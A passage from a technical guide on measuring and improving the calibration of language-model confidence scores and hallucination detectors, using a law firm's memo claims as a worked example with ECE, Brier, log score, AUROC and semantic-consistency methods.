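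A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no improvement over the constant baseline, and negative values have no lower limit. The firm's score has a skill score of 1 − 0.0890/0.09, or about 0.01, so its squared error is only about 1% lower than if every claim were rated 0.90. That constant rating has a skill score of 0, even though its ECE is 0.

### The log score and AUROC

The log score is the average of $-\ln q_i$, where $q_i$ is the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. For a claim with a confidence of 0.98, the penalty is 0.02 if the claim is correct and 3.91 if it is wrong, since $q_i$ is then 0.02. The firm's confidence scores have an average penalty of 0.319, compared with 0.325 for always stating 0.90.

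The log score and the Brier score differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. The Brier penalty for one claim cannot exceed 1, while the log penalty has no upper limit. A single wrong claim with a confidence of exactly 1 makes the average log penalty infinite. This would happen with Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidences in Dai and Wang's test, since about a fifth of the answers it rated 100 were wrong. Analysts usually cap confidence just below 1 to avoid this, but then the result depends partly on the cap.

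*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the log score splits into parts in the same way as the Brier score, and recommends the calibration part of either over ECE. Both scores reward stating one's true belief, which matters more when people supply the probabilities.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The firm's sample has 900 × 100 = 90,000 such pairs. The correct claim has the higher confidence in 48,625 of them, and 26,750 are ties. AUROC is therefore (48,625 + 13,375)/90,000, or 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't detect miscalibration.

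Changing the confidences while leaving the claims and labels alone shows what each measure misses:

| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier skill | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's score | 0.048 | 0.01 | 0.319 | 0.69 |
| Always 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Always 0.93 | 0.030 | −0.01 | 0.331 | 0.50 |
| Firm's score, all values halved | 0.446 | −2.16 | 0.765 | 0.69 |
| Firm's score, with 0.999 in place of 0.98 | 0.059 | 0.001 | 0.398 | 0.69 |
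| Firm's score, each value replaced by its group's accuracy | 0 | 0.05 | 0.301 | 0.69 |

Halving every confidence makes the values far too low but leaves AUROC unchanged. Raising 0.98 to 0.999 barely affects the Brier score, but it makes the log score worse than that of a constant 0.90, because 30 of the claims rated 0.98 are wrong. The last row shows the best result the firm could get by correcting each confidence value, though a fair test of the correction would need new claims. Even then, the skill score would be only 0.05. Most of the firm's problem is therefore weak discrimination, which adjusting the four values can't fix.

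ECE and AUROC often improve together, but neither can replace the other. In Dai and Wang's results, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.88, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was worse on both, at 0.15 and 0.79. But Qwen3-235B and LLaMA-4-Scout had slightly different AUROCs despite having the same ECE, 0.13.

### How grouping changes the ECE

The firm's score has four values, and each forms a natural group. Most scores can take thousands of values, so the analyst has to choose where one group ends and the next begins.

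If an analyst put the claims at 0.90 and 0.70 into one group, their average confidence would be 295/350. Because 295 of the 350 claims are correct, the calibration errors would cancel exactly, and the ECE would fall from 0.048 to 0.028. With all the claims in one group, it would fall to 0.008.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, grouping predictions never overstates the calibration error but can greatly understate it. For any choice of groups, they can construct a case in which the measured error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also measured the error of an image classifier after adjusting its confidence. With the usual 15 groups the error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer groups showed that it was at least twice that.

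Finer groups have their own problem, which is that each contains fewer claims. A group's measured accuracy varies by chance, and because ECE ignores the sign, every chance difference counts as an error. If a group's true accuracy equals its stated confidence $c$, the average gap that chance alone produces is about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n_k}}$$

If the firm's four confidences were exactly right, the ECE would still average about 0.013 in samples of 1,000 independent claims and about 0.041 in samples of 100. The latter is nearly the 0.048 of the miscalibrated score, so 100 claims would hardly be enough to distinguish the two scores by ECE. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) ran a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated model with 200 cases and 15 groups in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, and the ECE was systematically well above zero. This bias was worst for perfectly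 calibrated models, so it is a particular problem for anyone trying to confirm that a score is good.

### Debiased and smooth alternatives

One remedy is to estimate the part due to chance and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology for the squared calibration error, which is the calibration term of the Brier score:

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left[(c_k-a_k)^2 - \frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k-1}\right]$$

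For the firm's 1,000 claims, the correction reduces the calibration term from 0.0039 to 0.0034. If the firm had found the same proportions in only 200 claims, the correction would have reduced the term to 0.0011, so most of the apparent miscalibration could have been noise. The corrected estimate can be slightly negative, which means that the sample contains no sign of miscalibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a version for ECE, which simulates new accuracies around the observed ones and subtracts the average rise in ECE.

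Roelofs and colleagues propose ECE-sweep, which chooses the number of groups from the data. It starts with two groups of equal size and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one group to the next. The method assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises, which is reasonable for most scores but worth checking. ECE-sweep identified the best of three methods for adjusting confidence for seven of ten image classifiers, compared with three for ordinary ECE. They also found that groups with equal numbers of cases gave more accurate estimates than groups covering equal ranges of confidence. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies ECE-sweep to language models.

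*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) shows that tiny changes in confidence can also change ECE sharply. Suppose half of some claims are correct and software gives each claim a confidence of 0.5, so the ECE is zero. Now raise the confidence of the correct claims to 0.501 and lower that of the wrong ones to 0.499. The scores now separate correct claims from wrong ones perfectly, but the ECE rises to 0.499, because every claim at 0.501 is correct and every claim at 0.499 is wrong.

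Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE avoids these jumps by not using groups. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages the differences between outcome and confidence, giving more weight to claims with nearby confidences, and then adds up the sizes of these averages. The software sets how far "nearby" extends. If SmoothECE is small, changing the confidences slightly, on average, would make them calibrated.

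In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, SmoothECE stays close to zero even though the score has become perfect at finding errors. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) similarly objects that SmoothECE's diagrams don't show how well the confidences separate cases, which makes two adjustment methods hard to compare. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly reports SmoothECE together with ECE, the Brier score and AUROC.

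### Intervals that respect the documents

Every one of these figures needs an interval. If the firm's 1,000 claims were independent, standard formulas would give these approximate 95% intervals:

| Measure | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.048 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Brier skill score | 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.08 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.64 to 0.74 |

The score clearly ranks claims better than chance, but the sample can't settle whether its probabilities are any better than always saying 0.90.

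Claims from the same memo usually aren't independent, so the real intervals are probably wider. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on tests that ask several questions about each passage of text. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H.

The bootstrap handles this well if it resamples whole documents. The firm draws 50 memos at random from its 50, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the claims in each memo drawn, recomputes every measure, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Resampling single claims would break up the memos and make the interval too narrow. To compare two scores, the firm should compute both on the same draws and find the interval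 for the difference.

Fifty memos is still a small sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals based on the normal distribution fail with fewer than a few hundred items, and that the usual adjustment for clustered questions doesn't fix this. Bootstrapping the 50 memos avoids assuming a normal distribution, but the resulting intervals are probably also somewhat too narrow.

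Resampling adds noise, which raises ECE, so a bootstrap interval for ECE will almost never include zero, even for a perfectly calibrated score. A better check is to simulate labels from the stated confidences, as if the score were calibrated, and see how large ECE gets. For 1,000 independent claims, it would rarely exceed 0.025, so 0.048 is good evidence of miscalibration. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives an interval formula for the squared version of ECE.

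### Opposite errors in two subject areas

A score can match the error rate at every level and still mislead everyone who uses it. The firm's earlier score was perfectly calibrated on the whole sample, and 255 of the 300 claims at 0.85 were correct. Suppose half of those claims concerned contract law and half concerned tax:

| Subject | Claims at 0.85 | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
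|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 150 | 144 | 0.96 | −0.11 |
| Tax | 150 | 111 | 0.74 | +0.11 |
| Both | 300 | 255 | 0.85 | 0 |

A tax lawyer who trusts the 0.85 confidence score expects about 22 errors among 150 claims, but there are 39. Using narrower confidence groups would not reveal this because all 300 claims have the same score, so the firm has to split the sample by subject.

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict patients' conditions from several types of clinical data. Calibration error was much larger for the positive class (the patient has the condition) than for the negative class, but the overall ECE did not show this difference because it pooled the two. The difference persisted across model families and regardless of how many groups the researchers used.

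Useful subgroups for the memos include subject area, type of claim (a citation, a date, a holding) and the age of the source. The firm should choose them before looking at the results. Splitting 1,000 claims into ten subjects and four confidence levels leaves an average of 25 claims per cell, and some of those cells will look miscalibrated by chance. If the tax department matters most, labelling a few hundred more tax claims is better than dividing the same sample further.

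### Confidence along an agent's run

A claim in a finished memo gets one confidence. An agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as search, can state a new probability of success after each step. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose the Trajectory Proper Score for judging the whole sequence:

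$$\text{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,S(F_t, Y)$$

Here $F_t$ is the probability stated at step $t$, and $Y$ is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The function $S$ is a score such as the log or Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. The weights $w_t$ add up to one and, by default, are larger for earlier steps. In a three-step run, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

Suppose an agent states confidence levels of 0.9, 0.9 and finally 0.2, and then fails. Under the log score, the last statement alone gets −0.22, which looks good. The full run gets −1.96 because the agent was badly overconfident for most of it, when someone could still have stepped in.

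Raghu and colleagues tested the trajectory score on 201 runs of Gemma 4 31B on Tau2-Bench, a test for conversational agents. The model's stated probabilities clustered near 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Recalibrating them changed AUROC by only 0.01 but improved the log version of the score by 5.67. Part of that improvement probably reflects how the analysis capped values near 1. But the recalibrated probabilities beat the base rate by just 0.008, so they were better calibrated but added little information beyond the base rate.

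The method also has a version for runs that stop before the outcome is known. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, 145 of the 308 runs analysed hit the step limit. Scoring only the finished runs would leave out tasks that are probably harder. The simple version counts every unfinished run as a failure, which raised the average score for the model's recalibrated stated confidence from −0.816 to −0.657. The score rose because low confidence scores well when the label is "failure", not because the agent improved. A signal built from the token probabilities of the model's output averaged above 0.5, and its score fell by 2.07. The true outcomes of the unfinished runs are unknown, and all the experiments used one model in one setup, so the case for scoring every step is stronger so far than the case for any particular figure.

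### A minimum report

Firms that test a confidence score and vendors that sell one should publish at least the following. Expected calibration error (ECE) is also useful if the report states how the analyst formed the groups.

| Item | For the firm's score |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 1,000 claims from 50 memos, with the number that nobody could verify |
| Base rate | 90% of claims correct |
| Reliability diagram | The four groups, with the number of claims in each |
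| Brier skill score | 0.01 |
| AUROC | 0.69 |
| Intervals | For every measure, from resampling whole memos |
| Results by subgroup | The same figures for each subject area, with the number of claims and memos |

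## Turning token probabilities into a confidence score

Every measure in the last section uses one confidence score per claim, but a language model gives a probability for each token, so a 25-token claim has 25 probabilities. Turning these into one score requires several choices, and different choices can give very different scores for the same claim.

### From tokens to one number

The software has to request log-probabilities when the model writes the text, because a saved memo doesn't contain them. The firm should also record the temperature. In the earlier example, "appeal" had a probability of 66% at a temperature of 1 and 87% at 0.5. Depending on the software, the reported probabilities may be from before or after the temperature adjustment. A firm can find out which by sending the same prompt at two temperatures and comparing the figures for the first token. If the firm changes the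 temperature after a score passes a test, it needs to test the score again.

The next step is to join tokens into words. "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn." has ten tokens, including the full stop. With invented probabilities, it might look like this:

| Word | Token probabilities | Word probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chuck | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mangione | 0.90, 0.99 | 0.89 |
| plays | 0.50 | 0.50 |
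| the | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| flugelhorn | 0.60, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.57 |
| . | 0.97 | (dropped) |

Each token's probability already takes the earlier tokens into account, so multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens gives the probability of the whole word. Nearly all the uncertainty about "flugelhorn" is in its first token, because few words begin that way and the other three tokens are therefore easy to predict. If the firm averaged token probabilities instead of word probabilities, those three tokens would make a rare word look safer than a common one.

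Punctuation mostly reflects where a sentence ends, so the firm can drop it. The geometric mean is 0.86 for all ten tokens and 0.74 for the five words. The firm could also drop "the", but it should keep "not" and the decimal point in a sum of money.

There are three common ways to combine the remaining probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$:

$$\text{product} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t \qquad \text{geometric mean} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\Big)^{1/n} \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_t\, p_t$$

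They can disagree sharply:

| Probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens at 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 9 tokens at 1.00 and one at 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 100 tokens at 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 99 tokens at 1.00 and one at 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The product is the probability that the model writes exactly these words in this order, so it falls as the text gets longer, whether or not the text is true. The geometric mean corrects for length but can hide a single doubtful word, as the last row shows. The minimum identifies that word, but the word may be doubtful for a harmless reason. In the sentence about Mangione, the minimum is the harmless 0.50 for "plays", but the 0.57 for "flugelhorn" is more relevant to a reviewer who wants to know about the instrument.

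Entropy uses the alternatives as well as the chosen token. At each position it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v)$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. In the example with "appeal", "claim", "case" and "banana", the entropy at temperature 1 is 0.86. It would be 0.86 even if the program had drawn "banana", so entropy measures how open the choice was and ignores what the program chose. It can also exceed 1, so it can't serve as a confidence score until someone fits a conversion to probabilities.

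The firm should compute several of these numbers and compare their AUROC on its labelled claims. The one with the highest AUROC still needs recalibrating, because none of these numbers is a probability that the claim is true.

When answers come from a fixed list, their probabilities also need to be divided by their total. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, asked models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, gave the four letters 99% of the probability on average. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, gave them 24%, and the rest went to tokens that weren't answers. Suppose a base model gives A 0.12, B 0.06, and C and D 0.03 each. Dividing by the total of 0.24 raises A to 0.50. Without that division, the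 score would mostly show how well the model followed the format. Müller and colleagues found that dividing improved calibration.

### Which interfaces still return log-probabilities

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) recommended them to developers who wanted more reliable applications. Google has since withdrawn them from newer models. When a developer asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them.

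OpenAI's interface rejects requests for log-probabilities from many of its reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote the error message and report that GPT-5.1 still returned some log-probabilities. OpenAI allowed GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to return them only with reasoning effort set to "none". According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. OpenAI's *gpt 5.6* lists it for GPT-5.6 too.

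| Where the model runs | Model | Log-probabilities in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None, if the rule for GPT-5.4 still applies |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.6 | At most with reasoning turned off; needs a test request |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 nano | Yes, with up to 20 alternatives per token |
| Google | Gemini 3.X | No |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to J_Kvt |
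| The firm's own computers | Models with public weights | Yes |

The entry for GPT-4.1 nano comes from a working request that a user posted in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Flash is less certain, because a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that the 2.5 models had also stopped returning logprobs. For any vendor, a test request is better evidence of current support than an old announcement.

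Models with public weights are the dependable source of token probabilities, although the software may still limit what users see. Müller and colleagues ran theirs with vLLM, which gave them the 20 most likely tokens at each position. They had to exclude one base model, Gemma 3 27B, because none of the four answer letters appeared among its top 20. A firm that drafts with a closed model could run an open one over the finished memo and record the probability of each token. Those probabilities would measure how predictable the memo is to the open model. This score differs from the drafting model's own probabilities and needs its own test.

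### What next-word training calibrates

Training gives good reason to expect a base model's token probabilities to be calibrated for predicting words. It adjusts the model to lower its log loss, the penalty described earlier, on the token that comes next. Suppose a model often gives a token 0.70 in places where it comes next only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.60 in those places, and sharing the difference among the other tokens, would cut the average loss there by about 0.023. After long training, few corrections this simple should remain. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that base models usually are calibrated in this sense.

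Calibrated token probabilities help directly when one token contains the whole answer, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test. But training rewards the model for predicting what people wrote. If most of the training text states an outdated rule, a model whose token probabilities are perfectly calibrated to that text will give the outdated rule a high probability. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

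A correct answer can also have several wordings. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.1. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.9, but if the program samples the third wording, the product of its token probabilities is only 0.1.

The opposite problem occurs when a model commits to a wrong answer early. Suppose a model writing a memo is about to name the leading case, and the first token of the wrong case has a probability of 0.2. If that token is sampled, the other 19 tokens of the citation might each have a probability of 0.99, because they naturally follow from the first. The geometric mean is then 0.91. Only the first token has a low probability, and a later paragraph that discusses the wrong case may have no low-probability tokens at all.

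### Calibration over meanings

Adding up the wordings of each answer deals with the Paris problem, and the total might also be calibrated for truth. Nakkiran and colleagues worked out when this should happen. They write $p(z \mid x)$ for the probability that a model gives the text $z$ in answer to the question $x$, and they use a function $B$ to map each text to its meaning. The probability of meaning $k$ is

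$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

Nobody can list every possible wording, so they estimated the sum by drawing 50 answers at temperature 1 and counting how many had each meaning. For most factual answers, a second language model extracted the short answer from the text. The semantic confidence is the share of the 50 answers that have the most common meaning. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

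Their argument begins with the same kind of correction as before. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on some questions but is right on only 60% of them. Making every wording of its most common answer slightly less likely would lower its log loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction would lower its log loss.

They then assume that training a base model removes any such error that the model can easily learn to correct. This is plausible, but they have only partial proofs of it.

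Some corrections are easier to learn than others. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it has to change the probability of the first token. It can do this only if its internal calculations already contain a good estimate of how often it will end up answering "Paris". The model can have this estimate without knowing the correct answer, because it only has to predict its own. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for questions like the capital of France, but doesn't predict it for a long calculation whose result emerges only at the end.

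Over 650 experiments tested this on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Each model answered in a few words, in a full sentence, or with its reasoning written out first.

| Model and style of answer | Theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, short answer or sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated |
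| Base model, written reasoning | No promise | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Instruction-tuned model, any style | No promise | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |

For base models giving direct answers, neither size nor accuracy made much difference to calibration. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, although they got more questions wrong.

Base models that reason in writing are underconfident because their most common answer can be right even when many of their attempts are wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts at a sum reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over different mistakes, the semantic confidence is only 0.60, but the most common answer is right. If this happens on most questions, the accuracy is close to 100%.

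A comparison of three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model suggests that preference training is the part of instruction tuning that harms calibration. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained on people's preferences between answers, which was significantly miscalibrated. Imitation training uses the log loss, so the earlier argument about that loss still applies to it, while preference training uses a different objective.

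They also tested the mechanism more directly by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how a model's answers would be distributed. They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles on school mathematics problems. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was usually well calibrated. This is a correlation within one model family and one dataset, but it fits the theory and is hard to explain by differences in the answer key, because the add-on was never given the correct answers.

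The favourable result gives a law firm little reassurance about models that draft memos. These models are instruction-tuned, and many reason in writing before they answer, so they don't meet the conditions under which the theory predicts calibration.

### Drift in long texts

The experiments on meanings used single questions, but a memo may run to thousands of tokens. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied what happens to a model's token probabilities as a text gets longer. They call a model $\hat p$ entropy calibrated if

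$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \hat p}\,[-\ln \hat p(Y)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\,[-\ln \hat p(Y)]$$

The left side is the model's entropy, which is its average log penalty on text it has written itself. The right side is its average log penalty on human-written text $Y$, which has distribution $p^*$. If the left side is larger, the model's writing is more erratic than its performance on human text would justify. If it is smaller, the writing tends to become repetitive.

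Cao and colleagues gave 19 base models from four families the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles, 5,000 short stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems, and let them write up to 1,024 tokens for each. The penalty per token stayed level or fell slightly towards the end of human text, but kept rising on the models' own text. A model learns to continue human writing but then has to continue its own, so a small oddity becomes part of the text it works from and leads to more oddities.

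Larger models might be expected to avoid this, so the researchers first worked out how fast the problem should shrink. In their simplified version, a model goes off course after it writes a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the $r$-th commonest token is proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, then the chance of writing such a token after training on $m$ tokens is proportional to

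$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

For ordinary English, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. There are always new rare words that the model has seen once. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5 and the exponent is about −0.33. They then measured how the gap between the two sides of the equation changed with the size of the model:

| Text | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
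|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Short stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Making a model ten times larger shrinks the gap by only about a quarter if the exponent is −0.13, but by more than half if it is −0.35. The measurements are fairly close to the predictions, but three datasets are too few to confirm the theory.

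Long texts from today's models rarely become nonsense, because developers and users suppress unlikely tokens. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature reduced entropy but raised the log loss on human text. Instruction tuning had the same two effects, and it pushed the entropy of some of the largest models below their log loss. They proved that a method could in theory correct the entropy without raising the loss, but it is impractical because it would need a separate predictor of future entropy for every position and candidate token.

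Entropy calibration concerns averages over whole texts and doesn't measure truth, but it gives the firm a reason to check whether a given confidence score corresponds to the same error rate on page one of a memo as on page ten. A simple test is to draw one reliability diagram for claims from the first third of each memo and another for claims from the last third.

### Long scientific answers

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included an early and influential comparison of the model's token probabilities before and after instruction tuning. Its plots showed a larger calibration error after tuning. The report covered only one model and didn't examine how the confidence scores themselves had changed.

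Müller and colleagues extended the comparison to up to 20 versions of public-weight models from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Qwen, Google and DeepSeek. In their first experiment, the models answered multiple-choice questions that ranged from factual recall to graduate-level science. Each model answered with a letter, and the researchers used the probability it assigned to that letter as its confidence.

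Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question. Müller and colleagues call this polarisation and distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence, where scores can still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A fully polarised score is about the same for every answer, so no recalibration can make it useful. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were largely free of polarisation, so instruction tuning doesn't inevitably cause it. Calibration error also tended to rise from factual recall to questions that need several steps of reasoning.

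The researchers may go too far when they say that polarised scores have lost all their information. Scores of 0.9990 and 0.9999 look identical on a calibration plot, but the difference between them could still help rank right answers above wrong ones. The researchers argue that differences this small are mostly noise, but they chose not to judge the methods by AUROC, which would test that claim. A firm with polarised scores should compute AUROC from the log-probabilities before discarding the scores.

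Results for reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and then gave the final letter a probability close to 1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options as they reasoned, and their final probabilities stayed more spread out and were often at least as well calibrated as those of base models. The most likely cause is a difference in training, but the developers don't publish enough detail to confirm it. The Magistral result should be treated with some caution because the model's reasoning almost never finished within the limit, so the researchers had to cut it off and add a sentence telling the model to answer.

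The second experiment tested confidence in long answers. Twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models each answered 250 questions from every dataset ten times. The models assessed each of the four options in multiple-choice questions separately, so each model gave 10,000 responses per multiple-choice dataset, compared with 2,500 for arithmetic. The seven datasets, one in two parts, called for 57,500 responses per model. To save money, the researchers halved one model's share of the hardest questions, which left 685,000 responses in total. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on graduate-level science.

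They compared four ways of getting a confidence score from the same responses:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes the probability that its answer is right | A few high values dominate; little relation to accuracy |
| P(True) | The model labels its answer true or false, and the label's token probability is the score | Often close to 1, whether or not the answer is right |
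| Claim-conditioned probability | Software checks whether alternative tokens would change the meaning, then multiplies the token scores | Close to zero for long answers |
| Answer consistency | The share of the ten responses that reach the same answer | Rises with accuracy; the best calibrated |

The third method fails because it multiplies token probabilities. Even if each of 2,403 tokens scored 0.999, the product would be 0.09. P(True) depends on a token probability, so it shows the same polarisation as in the first experiment. Stated confidence did somewhat better in the gpt-oss models on hard questions.

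Answer consistency did well with instruction-tuned models and with long written reasoning, the two conditions in which Nakkiran and colleagues often found poor calibration. Müller and colleagues present their result as an extension of the earlier one, but they scored every response, while Nakkiran and colleagues tested only the most common answer to each question. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues also counted a response as correct if it rightly rejected a wrong option. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be perfectly consistent and right 75% of the time.

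Their main summary figure is also a correlation between confidence and accuracy across groups of responses. Like the correlations in Mu-SHROOM, it doesn't test calibration, so it supports only the claim that consistency tracks accuracy better than the other methods do. They also inspected calibration plots and describe the scores as well aligned. The total of 685,000 responses overstates the evidence, because each dataset contributes only 250 questions and ten answers to the same question are far from independent.

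The ranking of the four methods is still convincing, because the gap was large and appeared across models and subjects. The practical difficulty for the firm is that ten responses cost about ten times as much as one, and a claim in a memo has no answer letter to compare. The firm would have to turn each claim into a question, such as "Within how many days must a party file?", and then group the answers by meaning. Müller and colleagues left out semantic entropy, a related method for detecting hallucinations, partly because software in their trials often split one long scientific answer into tens or hundreds of trivial claims.

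Repetition also can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. In the memo about the federal agency, if the model answered "30 days" in all ten responses, the false claim would have a consistency of 1.0.

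## Testing hallucination detectors as probabilities

A hallucination signal is any score meant to flag invented content. Getting one from token probabilities takes the least computation. Other methods compare several answers to the same question, ask the model about its own answer, or train a classifier on examples of errors. Some published tests of these methods report only how well the scores rank errors and leave calibration untested.

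### Agreement among repeated answers

Answer consistency is the simplest agreement-based score, and it did best on Müller and colleagues' long scientific answers. For the memo about the federal agency, suppose the software collects ten answers to the same question about the deadline, and seven give 30 days, two give 60 and one gives 14. If the memo gives 30 days, its score is 0.7.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. The software first sorts them into groups. In the version that *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* describes, GPT-4.1 compares the answers in pairs, and two answers share a group if each implies the other. If $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

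$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

For groups of 7, 2 and 1, this is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.80. Other splits of ten answers give:

| Sizes of the groups | Share of the largest group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

An even split between two answers has a lower entropy than the 7-2-1 split, although its largest group is smaller. The entropy is also calculated for the question as a whole, so it doesn't depend on which answer the memo contains. It is 0.80 whether the memo says 30 days or 14, while the share of agreeing answers falls from 0.7 to 0.1. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, 2.30, and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.65. This isn't the probability that the claim is true, although it looks like a confidence score. The correct answer here is 60 days, so the memo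 would be wrong in either case.

A memo contains many claims, so the software has to compare each of them with the repeated answers. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, sort the methods into four families:

| Family | How it scores a claim |
|---|---|
| Claim against whole answers | Tests whether each new answer supports the claim and averages the results |
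| Claim against claims | Splits the new answers into claims too, and uses the closest match in each |
| Claim as a question | Turns the claim into a question and compares repeated answers to it |
| Graph | Links every distinct claim to the answers that support it and measures how central the claim is |

The first and simplest family did as well as or better than the more complex ones. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. Bouchard and colleagues compared the methods on both calibration and detection.

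Even the simplest family needs a rule for new answers that don't mention the claim. Suppose a second draft of the memo leaves out the deadline, and the software that tests for support assigns probabilities of 0.05 to "supports", 0.05 to "contradicts" and 0.90 to "neither". Bouchard and colleagues use three formulas. The probability of support is 0.05, one minus the probability of contradiction is 0.95, and support divided by support plus contradiction is 0.50. The first counts the omission against the claim, the second counts it in favor, and the third counts it neither way, so the three scores can't all be calibrated.

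### Asking the model about its answer

Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, and asking the model once how sure it is may be enough. The model can state its confidence as a percentage or as a phrase from "very low" to "very high", which the software converts to a number. Another measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token "true" when the software asks whether the answer is correct. Computing it requires an interface that returns log-probabilities.

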